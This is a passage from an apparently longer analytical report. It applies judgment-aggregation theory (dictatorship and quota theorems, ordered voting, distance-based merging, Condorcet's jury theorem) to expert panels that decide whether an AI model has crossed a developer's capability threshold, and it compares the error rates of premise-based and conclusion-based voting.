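Each contradictory set now contains exactly one "yes". A step from a "yes" to a "no" would need a set with two, so no chain of steps leads from "yes" to "no". The agenda is therefore not path-connected, and the dictatorship theorem does not apply. One rule that works is to accept any of the four propositions that at least one member accepts. Majority voting can still fail, because two of the sets contain three verdicts.

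If Anthropic reworded A to make it a separate question from D, the dictatorship theorem would then apply to the threshold. The clearer wording still seems better, because the theorem limits only panels that vote separately on all four propositions, and a panel can choose not to vote on T.

### What each condition buys and what dropping it costs

Dietrich and List think their theorems are mainly useful for showing which conditions a group must relax to reach consistent judgments. A threshold panel can therefore compare what it would lose by giving up each condition.

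**Universal domain** lets a developer adopt a rule before it knows what the members will think. Without it, the panel relies on their opinions fitting a pattern the rule can handle. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) identifies one such pattern, *unidimensional alignment*. Members are aligned if they can stand in a single line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it.

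| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| T | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Majority voting on this panel accepts P and rejects Q and T, as member 3 does. With an odd number of aligned members, the middle member is always in the majority, so the panel's verdicts are consistent if that member's are.

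The three members in the original example can't be aligned. Only member 3 rejects P, only member 2 rejects Q, and only member 1 accepts T. Each would have to stand at an end of the line, but only two can.

Alignment is plausible if members differ mainly in how impressed they are by AI in general. It is less plausible if a developer has deliberately chosen specialists from different fields, since one may doubt P and another may doubt Q for unrelated reasons. Discussion might produce alignment, but the chair can't count on it, and pressure to agree might keep a member from raising a doubt that the panel needed to hear.

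List also describes a weaker pattern that is enough for majority voting to give consistent answers, in which every minimal contradiction contains two answers that nobody accepts together. The original example would fit this pattern if everyone who thought a novice could create a known threat also thought the model's help was meaningful. Nobody would then accept both Q and "not T", as member 3 does.

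**Completeness** guarantees a verdict. A panel that may leave questions open can stay consistent by setting a high quota for every answer. But it may then accept P and Q without accepting T, and it will naturally want to accept whatever follows from its other positions. List reports that, on agendas like those in the dictatorship theorem, adding this requirement leaves only *oligarchies*, in which the panel accepts an answer only if every member of a fixed inner group accepts it. If all members count equally, the inner group is the whole panel, and one dissenter is enough to leave T undecided. The developer would then have to specify in advance whether an undecided T triggers the safeguards.

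No one seriously supports giving up consistency. A panel could also accept P and Q but decline to draw the conclusion. List and Pettit consider and reject both options, because such irrational judgments could hardly guide action.

Dropping **anonymity** would undermine the point of having a panel, and it helps little if the panel keeps systematicity. Another of Dietrich and List's theorems implies that the only remaining rules are then dictatorships, even for a simple AND threshold. List and Pettit discuss a milder arrangement in which a chair decides only when the votes conflict, and members can appeal. This also gives up independence, since votes on P and Q affect whether the chair decides T. It would be easy to run, but one person would decide the cases that most divided the panel.

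Without the **unanimity** condition, a panel could adopt a constant rule, such as always returning "not crossed". That rule is consistent if the panel also rejects every premise. In *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, Filmus (2025) extended Dokow and Holzman's analysis to rules that need not respect unanimous votes, and checked the main results with the proof checker Lean.

Dropping **neutrality** does little harm when one error is worse than the other, and for a pure AND or pure OR threshold it is enough to allow a rule that meets the other conditions. It doesn't help with Anthropic's mixed threshold, because Step 1 of the proof shows, without assuming neutrality, that the same groups must be decisive for every answer.

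Under **independence**, as Mongin explains, nobody can change the panel's answer to one question by adding or removing others, but the choice of language for the propositions can still affect the result. Premise-based voting gives up independence for the conclusion, T, because members' opinions on T no longer decide the panel's verdict on T. A chair could therefore get either verdict on Anthropic's threshold by choosing how to split it into premises.

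List nevertheless thinks relaxing independence is probably the most convincing way out, and this seems right for thresholds. The connection rule already ties T to the premises, so it is natural for votes on the premises to affect the verdict on T. Some other rules that drop independence settle the propositions in a fixed order, while others choose the consistent set of positions closest to the ballots.

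### Possible conflicts and likely ones

The theorems show that every rule fails for some combination of ballots, but not how often such combinations arise. One can object that such failures might almost never occur, since members who have read the same test results will often agree. A panel that met a few times a year might use majority voting for a decade without contradicting itself.

A panel might therefore settle for a rule that is consistent in nearly every case. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) studied such rules for the AND threshold in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*. In their model, each member answers P and Q as if by tossing two coins, and the panel applies the same rule to P, Q and T. They proved that if the results are almost always consistent, the rule must almost always give the same result as an oligarchy or a constant rule. The match must get closer as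 inconsistencies get rarer.

This holds for panels of any size. Nehama proved an earlier version in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), but its guarantee weakened as the panel grew. That left open whether a large panel could be nearly consistent in some more democratic way.

The remaining rules are unattractive. A unanimity rule is consistent, but a panel that uses it hardly ever accepts anything. If nine members vote at random, the panel accepts P about once in 512 votes.

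Filmus and colleagues also weakened the demand for consistency. They required only that the panel rarely accept T unless it accepts both P and Q, and that it have at least some fixed chance of accepting T when it does accept both. Even then, the result must depend almost entirely on a small number of members that doesn't grow with the panel.

The result assumes that members vote at random. Real members' opinions on P and Q will tend to go together, so conflicts may be rarer on an actual panel, and the result doesn't predict how often they would occur there. It is mainly useful as evidence against the idea that a better way of counting votes could make conflicts negligible whatever the members think.

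Conflicts are also more likely when the panel's verdict matters most. Majorities can conflict only when members disagree about the premises, and they are most likely to disagree when the model is close to the threshold. If a model is far below a threshold, nearly everyone rejects the premises, and if it is far above an AND threshold, nearly everyone accepts them. In either case, all sensible rules give the same verdict as each other. Conflicts could therefore be common in close cases even if they are rare across all the panel's meetings.

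## Quotas, single objections, ordered votes and nearest consistent verdicts

The theorems only rule out meeting every condition at once. A panel that gives one up can change how many votes a proposition needs, settle the questions in a fixed order, pick the consistent verdict closest to its members' ballots, or talk until the ballots stop conflicting. The example is again OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. Member 1 accepts P (meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021), Q (a novice could create a known threat) and T (the model has crossed the threshold). Member 2 accepts only P, and member 3 accepts only Q.

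### How many votes rule out a contradiction

A *quota* is the number of votes a proposition needs before the panel accepts it. A quota rule sets a quota for each proposition and each denial, and these can differ. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, worked out exactly which quotas keep a panel's verdicts consistent.

Their argument counts "no" votes. Take a minimal contradiction of *k* propositions and a panel of *n* members. Each member's ballot is consistent, so each member rejects at least one of the *k*, which makes at least *n* rejections in total. A proposition with quota *m* can pass despite *n* − *m* rejections, but no more. If these allowances add up to less than *n*, the *k* propositions can't all pass. Rearranged, the condition is:

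sum of the *k* quotas > *n*(*k* − 1)

This condition has to hold for every minimal contradiction. If it fails for one, we can distribute the rejections so that each member rejects only one of its *k* propositions and all *k* still pass. With majority voting by three members, the quotas for {P, Q, not T} add up to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is one short because the sum has to be more than 3 × 2 = 6.

If a panel of *n* members must always answer either "yes" or "no", the quotas for a proposition and its denial must also add up to *n* + 1. For example, if P needs seven votes out of nine, "not P" needs three.

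For an AND threshold, only one rule meets these requirements. Let *p*, *q* and *t* be the quotas for P, Q and T. Their denials then have quotas *n* + 1 − *p*, *n* + 1 − *q* and *n* + 1 − *t*.

1. The contradiction {T, not P} requires *t* + (*n* + 1 − *p*) > *n*, so *t* is at least *p*. In the same way, {T, not Q} makes *t* at least *q*.
2. The contradiction {P, Q, not T} requires *p* + *q* + (*n* + 1 − *t*) > 2*n*, so *p* + *q* is at least *n* + *t*.
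3. Since *t* is at least *p*, *p* + *q* is at least *n* + *p*, and so *q* is at least *n*. No quota can be larger than the panel, so *q* = *n*. The same argument gives *p* = *n*, and then *t* = *n* by step 1.

The panel accepts P, Q or T only if no member objects. In the running example, member 3's objection defeats P, member 2's defeats Q, and either member's objection defeats T. The panel therefore finds that the model gives no meaningful help and that a novice using it would fail, although a majority disagrees with each finding.

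For an OR threshold, the same steps work with every "yes" and "no" swapped. One "yes" vote is then enough to accept either premise or the conclusion, so rejecting any of them requires every panel member to vote "no".

Quotas can give strange results elsewhere too. Dietrich and List consider a government that votes on whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether such weapons would require action. Under the only quotas that always give complete and consistent answers, the government needs a unanimous vote to find that the weapons exist but only a single vote to act, a rule Dietrich and List call "questionable".

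If the premises of Anthropic's mixed threshold, "T if and only if S or (D and A)", are independent, no choice of quotas guarantees complete and consistent verdicts. The dictatorship theorem then applies to the threshold, and a quota rule is not a dictatorship because it counts members equally.

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, give a quick test for thresholds like these, which also covers rules that don't count members equally. The test counts how many combinations of true and false premises make "crossed" true and how many make it false. If either count is exactly one, some rule other than dictatorship can decide each question by the votes on it. An AND threshold passes because it is crossed only when every premise is true. An OR threshold also passes, since it is crossed unless every premise is false. Anthropic's threshold fails because five of its eight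 combinations give a crossing and three don't.

Giving up equal votes doesn't help much, even with a threshold that passes. Nehring and Puppe proved that the remaining rules all rely on a fixed inner group, provided that extra support never hurts a proposition and every consistent verdict is possible. With an AND threshold, everyone in that group must agree before the panel accepts anything. A developer could therefore cut the number of people with a veto from nine to three, but it couldn't let a majority of those three decide.

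### When one member's "yes" is enough

A cautious developer might want safeguards to start as soon as any panel member sees a danger. With an OR threshold, the developer can apply this rule to every question. Any member who votes "crossed" accepts at least one of the conditions, so the panel accepts that condition too.

With an AND threshold, the same rule can produce inconsistent verdicts even on a panel of two. If one member accepts only P and the other only Q, each premise passes on a single vote, but nobody accepts T, so the panel unanimously finds "not crossed". This problem doesn't arise in the running example because member 1 accepts all three propositions, and one vote is enough to pass each.

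The panel could remove the contradiction by deriving T from the premises, but the result might be absurd. Google's automation level requires a model to be able to do the work of every research team. Suppose there are twenty teams and twenty panel members, and each member thinks the model could do the work of only one team, different from the one every other member has in mind. One vote is enough to find that the model can replace a team, so the panel finds that it can replace all twenty, although every member thinks it can replace only one.

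A safer way to let one person raise the alarm is to vote only on T, the claim that the whole threshold has been crossed. One vote can then be enough for "crossed", while "not crossed" needs everyone. Because the group doesn't vote on the premises, the result can't conflict with its verdicts on them. Clauses in company policies that let any one of several people act are consistent if they work this way.

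Requiring unanimity causes the opposite problem with an OR threshold. If half of a panel accepts only OpenAI's first condition for Critical cybersecurity and the other half accepts only the second, everyone votes "crossed" but neither condition passes.

A developer that wanted complete and consistent quotas would therefore have to base its level of caution on whether "and" or "or" joins the premises. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's High safeguards would need the agreement of the whole panel, while a single member could find that a model had crossed the Critical threshold and so halt further development. If a developer used the same premise in an AND threshold and an OR threshold, and the panel voted on both, that premise would need every vote for the first threshold but only one for the second.

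### Supermajorities and open questions

A panel that is allowed to leave questions open can use one high quota for every answer. Dietrich and List proved that such a rule is consistent exactly when the quota is more than *n* − *n*/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest minimal contradiction.

| What the panel judges | Largest minimal contradiction | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High threshold in biology, with P and Q | 3 | More than 2/3 |
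| Anthropic's threshold, with S, D and A | 3 | More than 2/3 |
| OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability | 6 | More than 5/6 |
| Google's automation level, with twenty teams | 21 | More than 20/21 |

In the last row, any panel of 21 or fewer must be unanimous. Anthropic's threshold needs no larger share than OpenAI's, even though it has an extra premise. An earlier result in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) based the required share on the number of questions, which would have meant more than three-quarters for Anthropic's four.

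On the three-member panel, a quota of more than two-thirds requires all three votes. P, Q and "not T" have only two supporters each, so the panel reaches no verdict on P, Q or T.

A panel of nine needs seven votes and does somewhat better. Suppose one member accepts both premises, four accept only P and four accept only Q. P and Q stay open at 5 to 4, and "not crossed" passes by 8 to 1. Now suppose five members accept both, two accept only P and two accept only Q. P and Q both pass by 7 to 2, but T stays open at 5 to 4. The panel has accepted everything a crossing requires but can't say that the model has crossed. When it takes three or more propositions together to produce a contradiction, and every answer has the same quota, only unanimity guarantees that a panel of three or more always accepts what follows from its other positions. List also points out that a high quota gives a veto to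 any large enough minority, here a third of the panel, which could lead to "stalemate".

The obvious remedy for the second panel is to draw the conclusion anyway. This is safe, because adding what follows from a consistent set of positions can't make it inconsistent. It is also less drastic than ordinary premise-based voting. When two premises each get seven votes out of nine, at least five members accept both, so a majority supports the conclusion. (On much larger panels the overlap can shrink to just over a third.)

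If T is still open after that, the developer needs a default, and which default is safe depends on the threshold. "Crossed" is a safe default for an AND threshold. It could contradict the panel's record only if seven members had rejected the same condition, but those seven would also have rejected T, so T would not be open. The same default can fail for an OR threshold. Suppose two members accept only the first condition, two accept only the second and five accept neither. The panel then rejects each condition by 7 to 2 but leaves T open at 4 to 5, and a default of "crossed" would contradict the two rejections.

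A developer can avoid this by adopting a default rule that safeguards apply while the question is open, without claiming that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did much the same when it applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. Under such a rule, on a panel of nine with a quota of seven, any three members who vote "crossed" can trigger the safeguards or keep them in place.

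### Voting in order

A panel can also take the questions one at a time and treat each answer as binding. If the earlier answers already settle a question, the panel records the answer they imply. Otherwise it votes. The result is always consistent, but it may depend on the order of the questions.

| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Third answer, derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, T | P: yes, 2 to 1 | Q: yes, 2 to 1 | Crossed |
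| T, P, Q | Not crossed, 2 to 1 | P: yes, 2 to 1 | Q: no |
| T, Q, P | Not crossed, 2 to 1 | Q: yes, 2 to 1 | P: no |

The panel's verdict is "crossed" if it votes on the premises first and "not crossed" if it votes on the conclusion first. The results in the first, second and third rows are identical to the ballots of members 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so a chair who chooses the order also chooses which member's opinion the panel adopts.

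The second row is also odd because the panel decides that the model has not crossed and that its help is meaningful, and from these infers that a novice could not create a known threat. That is a claim about what happens in laboratories, and most members think it is false. Dietrich and List found the same pattern in an example about weapons of mass destruction, where a government first decides to act, then agrees that action is right if and only if the weapons exist, and so has to infer that they exist. Dietrich and List thought it disturbing that a decision about what to do could settle a question of fact.

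Groups often have good reasons to take decisions in sequence. List mentions precedent, the cost of reversing a decision, and the credibility a government loses by going back on its word. A threshold panel might also get its test results at different times, and so settle P in March and Q only in June. But an early finding about a model rests on early evidence, so there is little reason to protect it from what the panel learns later. List notes that a group could instead give priority to the newest question and revise its older answers, but his results cover only the version in which older answers stand.

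When earlier votes bind later ones, members may also have a reason to vote against their own views. In List's example, three members of a government consider raising spending on education, health and defence. Each member supports a different two of the increases. All three oppose higher taxes, and they agree that making all three increases would require them. If they vote on taxes first, they reject a rise, approve more money for education and then for health, and can no longer approve more for defence. The member who wants more for health and defence, and cares most about defence, can vote against the health increase so that the defence increase remains possible. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three increases and must then accept a tax rise that every member opposes.

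Leaving aside quotas that have no effect, Dietrich and List showed that under ordered rules that always give complete answers, members never gain by voting falsely if and only if the order makes no difference. The order makes no difference only if the quotas meet the consistency condition, which for an AND threshold again means requiring unanimity to accept anything. An ordered vote keeps ordinary majorities, but the developer has to choose the order carefully and trust the members to vote honestly. Voting on the premises first seems the most natural order for a threshold, and it gives the same result as premise-based voting.

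### The closest consistent verdict

In *Collective Decision-Making without Paradoxes*, Pigozzi (2004) proposed merging ballots the way computer scientists merge conflicting databases. The method comes from Konieczny and Pino-Pérez, who studied how to merge sets of beliefs that disagree. It lists every verdict that obeys the connection rule, counts the questions on which each one differs from each member's ballot, and picks the verdict with the fewest differences in total.

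For the running example, the totals are:

| Consistent verdict | Differs from member 1 | Differs from member 2 | Differs from member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, crossed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| P, not Q, not crossed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not P, Q, not crossed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Not P, not Q, not crossed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three verdicts tie at 4. The one that rejects everything scores 5, so the only complete and consistent quota rule produces the verdict furthest from the members' views. The majority's answers (P, Q and "not crossed") would have scored 3, but they are excluded because they break the connection rule. Pigozzi concludes that the doctrinal paradox often hides a tie, and that a group should not expect to find a single best answer every time.

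The method has advantages on larger panels, which usually have fewer ties. When the majorities on P, Q and T conflict, it overturns the narrowest one. Suppose four members of a panel of nine accept both premises, three accept only P and two accept only Q. P passes by 7 to 2, Q passes by 6 to 3, and "crossed" fails by 4 to 5. The vote on T is the narrowest, so the method overturns it and the verdict is "crossed". On the panel where one member accepts both premises, four accept only P and four accept only Q, each premise passes by only 5 to 4 and "crossed" fails by 1 to 8. The verdict is then "not crossed", though the panel still has to choose which premise to reject. For two premises joined by "and", "crossed" wins outright exactly when the members who accept both outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q.

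The method also avoids the worst result of premise-based voting, which is to overrule a panel that unanimously votes "not crossed". This never happens with an AND threshold, because no other majority can be as large. The five members who opposed tracking persuasion for five different reasons would get the verdict they voted for, but the method would produce a five-way tie over which criterion persuasion had failed to meet.

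The method also works with incomplete or inconsistent ballots. On the panel that split over Anthropic's threshold, member 3 might refuse to answer the question about the cause of "this doubling". If the count skips that answer, a single verdict wins with a total of 3: progress has doubled, automation is not a plausible cause, and the models have not crossed. The count can also include a ballot that breaks the connection rule, such as one from a member who votes by a probability cutoff, although that ballot can never become the verdict.

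The wording of the ballot still matters. If everyone on that panel answers, the verdicts that match the three members' ballots tie at 4, and one of them is "crossed". If "D and A" is added to the ballot as a separate question, the "crossed" verdict scores 6 and the two "not crossed" verdicts score 5, even though nobody's opinion has changed. The new question counts the same disagreement a second time. A member may also gain by voting falsely. In the running example, member 3 could vote "no" on Q despite believing it. The majorities would then agree on P, not Q and "not crossed", which would break the tie in member 3's favour.

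Pigozzi offers two ways of handling a tie. One is to look for what the tied verdicts share. Two of the three reject the conclusion, so the group might settle on "not crossed". But the tied verdicts are the members' own ballots, so this amounts to a vote on the conclusion. The other is to prefer the verdict that spreads disagreement most evenly, so that a total made up of 2, 2 and 2 beats one made up of 5, 1 and 0. That doesn't help here, because all three tied verdicts have the same spread of 0, 2 and 2. A developer would have to add a casting vote or a default, and a cautious default would resolve this tie as "crossed".

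The computation can grow quickly because each independent premise doubles the number of consistent verdicts. Two premises give four, twenty give about a million and forty give about a trillion. A single AND threshold doesn't require checking them all, because the panel only has to compare accepting everything with rejecting its most weakly supported premise. The problem is harder when many thresholds share premises, because changing one answer may force changes in several others. Some methods are faster than checking every verdict, but no known method is fast for every large agenda.

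### Lining up the members

All these rules take the ballots as fixed, but discussion might change them until the members fit List's unidimensional alignment, an ordering of members along a single line that keeps majority verdicts consistent when the panel has an odd number of members. With an even number, the panel accepts what the middle two members both accept and leaves only tied questions open. In an ordered vote on an aligned panel, the order of questions doesn't matter and nobody gains by voting falsely.

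List suggests that this could come about through what he calls "structural agreement", in which the members first agree on a single scale that describes their differences. Each proposition has a point on the scale where opinion switches from "no" to "yes". In the running example, the scale might be how much a member thinks the model knows about practical laboratory work. If the switch comes at a lower point for P than for Q, everyone who accepts Q also accepts P. Member 3 breaks this pattern by accepting Q but not P.

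Discussion could bring member 3 into alignment in two ways, with opposite verdicts. If member 3 comes to accept P, the panel finds "crossed" by 2 to 1. If member 3 gives up Q, the panel accepts P, rejects Q and finds "not crossed". Its majorities are then consistent even though no two members have the same ballot. Alignment removes the contradiction without requiring agreement, but it isn't evidence that the verdict is right.

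The best evidence on whether discussion has this effect comes from Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues and then answer it again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) compared people's rankings of policies before and after discussion. Rankings are *single-peaked* when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This is the equivalent of alignment for rankings, and it prevents Condorcet's cycles. After discussion, the rankings were closer to single-peaked. The version published in 2013 reports larger gains on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. The gains were not just a by-product of people coming to agree.

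This is encouraging, but the polls measured preferences between policies, whereas a threshold panel judges whether a model can do something. The polls also found only movement towards the pattern, and a panel of three can still contradict itself if just one member doesn't fit it. The effect was weaker on prominent issues, so it may also be weak among specialists who have argued about AI danger for years.

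Simulations give a further reason for caution. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) simulates people who revise their rankings as they hear one another's. Discussion tended to bring the group closer to a slightly looser version of single-peakedness, in which people may be indifferent between their top options. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences. A panel member who has already published a view on the AI model might well have this bias.

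A panel can collect ballots on P, Q and T after the meeting to check whether discussion has made the majorities consistent. If they still conflict, the panel will need another rule, preferably one the developer chose before anyone saw the votes.

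## How often the two procedures conflict and which errors each makes

A developer choosing between premise-based and conclusion-based voting needs to know how often the two would give different verdicts, and which verdict is more likely to be right when they do. How often they differ depends on how opinions are spread across the panel, and which is more likely to be right depends on how well the panel's members judge the premises. P and Q are again the two premises of OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry.

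### How often majorities conflict

Each member can accept both premises, only P, only Q or neither, so three members can vote in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The procedures conflict only when one member accepts both premises, another only P and the third only Q, which can happen in six ways. If all 64 ways are equally likely, the chance of a conflict is 6/64, or 9.4 per cent.

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the chance of conflict for larger panels. It is 21.6 per cent with 11 members and 24.9 per cent with 31, and approaches 25 per cent as the panel grows. On a large panel of this kind, P and Q each pass half the time, so both pass a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both, so a majority almost never votes "crossed". The figures are the same for an OR threshold, with every "yes" and "no"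 swapped.

The two procedures conflict more often under Anthropic's mixed threshold, "S or (D and A)". If each member is equally likely to hold any of the eight combinations of opinions on S, D and A, the procedures conflict in 54 of the 512 possible patterns for a three-member panel, or 10.5 per cent. This rate approaches 37.5 per cent as the panel grows. Five of the eight combinations meet the threshold, so a large panel that votes on the conclusion nearly always finds a crossing, while premise-based voting finds no crossing three-eighths of the time.

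Real members don't vote at random, so some opinions can be more likely than others in List's model, but every member has the same chances of holding each opinion and forms opinions independently. For three members, the chance of a conflict is then six times the product of the chances that a member accepts both premises, only P and only Q. It is highest, at 22 per cent, when each of those chances is one-third. If each member has a 45 per cent chance of accepting both premises, a 45 per cent chance of accepting neither, and a 5 per cent chance each of accepting only P or only Q, the chance of a conflict is 0.7 per cent. A panel of specialists could exceed the 22 per cent limit because its members' chances differ, as when a biologist tends to doubt Q and an engineer tends to doubt P.

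As the panel grows, the chance of a conflict usually heads towards either one or zero. List proved that it tends to one if a member is more likely than not to accept P, more likely than not to accept Q, but less likely than not to accept both. If any of those three inequalities points the other way, it tends to zero. On a large panel the share of members who hold each opinion settles close to the chance of holding it, so the majorities become predictable. Some of List's figures show how this works:

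| Chance of accepting both, only P, only Q, neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 30%, 25%, 25%, 20% | 11% | 32% | 71% | over 99% |
| 49%, 20%, 20%, 11% | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| 51%, 20%, 20%, 9% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |
| 33%, 33%, 33%, 1% | 22% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% |

The third and fourth rows differ by only two percentage points, which barely affects the results for three members but moves the results for very large panels in opposite directions. A threshold panel is more likely to have five members than a thousand, so the left-hand columns are the relevant ones. They suggest that conflicts would occur regularly on a divided panel but would not be the usual result.

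There is little evidence from real votes. List cites a study of a 1990 referendum in California, in which voters passed two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the other. Fewer than 6 per cent of the voters in the sample had chosen that combination, so it would presumably have failed if voted on as a package. But an electorate voting on policies is very different from a few experts who have read the same test results.

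### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual starting point for asking which procedure is more accurate is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. A panel of *n* members, with *n* odd, votes on one yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each member is right with probability *r*, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. The chance that the majority is right is then

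Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* members are right, and the sum covers every *k* that makes a majority. If *r* is above one half (and below one), the majority of three or more members is more reliable than a single member, and its chance of being right tends to one as the panel grows. With *r* = 0.7, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time with three members, 84 per cent with five and 94 per cent with thirteen. If *r* is below one half, adding members makes the majority worse.

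Bovens and Rabinowicz note in *Democracy and Argument* that some of the assumptions can be loosened. Members may differ in skill if their average skill is high enough, and they may listen to the same opinion leaders if those leaders don't have too much influence.

For a threshold with several premises, the theorem can apply to the premises and fail for the conclusion. Suppose a model has crossed an AND threshold with two premises, and each member is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, with the two judgments independent. A member votes "crossed" only if they get both premises right, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time. Because members are right more than half the time about each premise but less than half the time about the conclusion, a larger panel makes premise-based voting more reliable in this case and conclusion-based voting less reliable.

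List proved that if both premises are true and members' accuracy is between 50 and 71 per cent, the chance of a conflict tends to one as the panel grows. If accuracy is above 71 per cent or either premise is false, the chance tends to zero. The cutoff is √0.5, or about 71 per cent, because a member with that accuracy has a one-in-two chance of judging both premises correctly. It rises with the number of premises, to 87 per cent for an AND threshold with five premises and 97 per cent for one with twenty.

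### Five members who are right 70 per cent of the time

With five members and *r* = 0.7, the majority is right about any one premise with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If a model has crossed an AND threshold, premise-based voting detects it when the majorities on P and Q are both right, which has probability 0.837 × 0.837 = 0.70. Under conclusion-based voting, each member votes "crossed" with probability 0.49. Using 0.49 in place of 0.7 in the same formula gives a probability of 0.48 that a majority of the five votes "crossed", which is no better than one member deciding alone.

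If P is true and Q is false, the model has not crossed the threshold. Premise-based voting gives a false alarm when the panel is right about P (probability 0.837) and wrong about Q (0.163), which happens with probability 0.837 × 0.163 = 0.14. In conclusion-based voting, each member wrongly votes "crossed" with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and a majority does so with probability 0.07.

The figures for an OR threshold follow by swapping "yes" and "no" throughout. A model that meets neither condition has not crossed, but a member says so only after correctly rejecting both, which again happens 49 per cent of the time. The other 51 per cent of the time the member votes "crossed". The full set of errors is:

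| Threshold | True premises | Kind of error | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Both | Missed crossing | 30% | 52% |
| AND | One | False alarm | 14% | 7% |
| AND | Neither | False alarm | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| OR | Neither | False alarm | 30% | 52% |
| OR | One | Missed crossing | 14% | 7% |
| OR | Both | Missed crossing | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Premise-based voting misses fewer crossings than conclusion-based voting but raises more false alarms when the threshold is an AND, and the reverse is true when it is an OR. A developer therefore can't adopt either one as the cautious procedure for all its thresholds.

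The gap narrows as members improve. For an AND threshold and five members, it changes like this:

| Accuracy on each premise | Crossings detected, premise-based | Crossings detected, conclusion-based | False alarms with one true premise, premise-based | False alarms with one true premise, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 25% | 22% | 9% |
| 70% | 70% | 48% | 14% | 7% |
| 80% | 89% | 75% | 5% | 3% |
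| 90% | 98% | 95% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Nobody knows where a real threshold panel would fall in this table, but its members will probably be less accurate on models close to the threshold than on others.

With Anthropic's mixed threshold, either procedure can return "yes" when the other returns "no". Miyashita proved in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* that this holds for every threshold that genuinely mixes AND and OR.

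In practice, Anthropic's threshold behaves more like an OR threshold. Suppose progress has doubled because of extra computing power, so that D is true and S and A are false. Five members judge the three premises independently, each with 70 per cent accuracy on each premise. They give a false alarm 28 per cent of the time if they vote on the premises and 40 per cent if they vote on the conclusion. If automation did cause the doubling, both procedures detect the crossing about 75 per cent of the time, so voting on the premises is better for this pair of cases.

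### Which error costs more

Let *m* again be the harm from a missed crossing and *f* the harm from a false alarm. Moving the five-member panel from conclusion-based to premise-based voting on an AND threshold has three effects. It detects another 21.9 per cent of crossings, adds false alarms in 7.1 per cent of cases with one true premise, and adds them in 2.0 per cent of cases with none. (These are also the chances of a conflict in each case, since every conflict means that one procedure is right and the other wrong.) The move reduces expected harm if

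(chance both are true) × 21.9 × *m* > [(chance one is true) × 7.1 + (chance neither is true) × 2.0] × *f*

The answer therefore depends on how likely the premises were before the panel voted. If they are independent and equally likely, the more alarm-prone procedure does less expected harm when *m*/*f* is greater than:

| Chance that each premise is true | AND threshold: choose premise-based voting above | OR threshold: choose conclusion-based voting above |
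|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 13.3 | 13.8 |

A developer that thinks a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of a 5 per cent cutoff, should choose the alarm-prone procedure in every row. A developer that thinks the ratio is closer to 3 should choose it only when the premises are fairly likely to be true before any verdicts are given. If a model almost certainly lacks the capability, even a cautious developer may prefer the procedure with fewer false alarms, because a crossing is so unlikely.

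The vote counts offer a more direct way to judge a particular conflict. Suppose each premise had a 50 per cent chance of being true before the vote, and three members with 70 per cent accuracy pass both premises by 2 to 1. On each premise, one "yes" cancels the "no", and the remaining "yes" makes the premise 70 per cent likely. The chance that the model has crossed the AND threshold is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. The evidence in the original three-member conflict is almost evenly balanced, so the decision should depend on which error would be worse.

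The same calculation applies to the panel of nine on which one member accepted both premises, four accepted only P and four accepted only Q. Each premise passed by 5 to 4, so the chance of a crossing is again 49 per cent, even though "crossed" lost by 8 to 1. If members judge the two premises independently, the count on the conclusion adds no information beyond the counts on the premises. If each premise had only a 20 per cent chance of being true before the vote, the same ballots would put the chance of a crossing at 14 per cent, which is below the cutoff for equal harms but well above the 5 per cent cutoff.

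A developer can also change the balance of errors by changing the number of votes required within the same procedure. If two votes out of five were enough for "crossed", conclusion-based voting would detect 80 per cent of crossed AND thresholds, more than premise-based voting does, but it would also give false alarms in 28 per cent of cases with one true premise.

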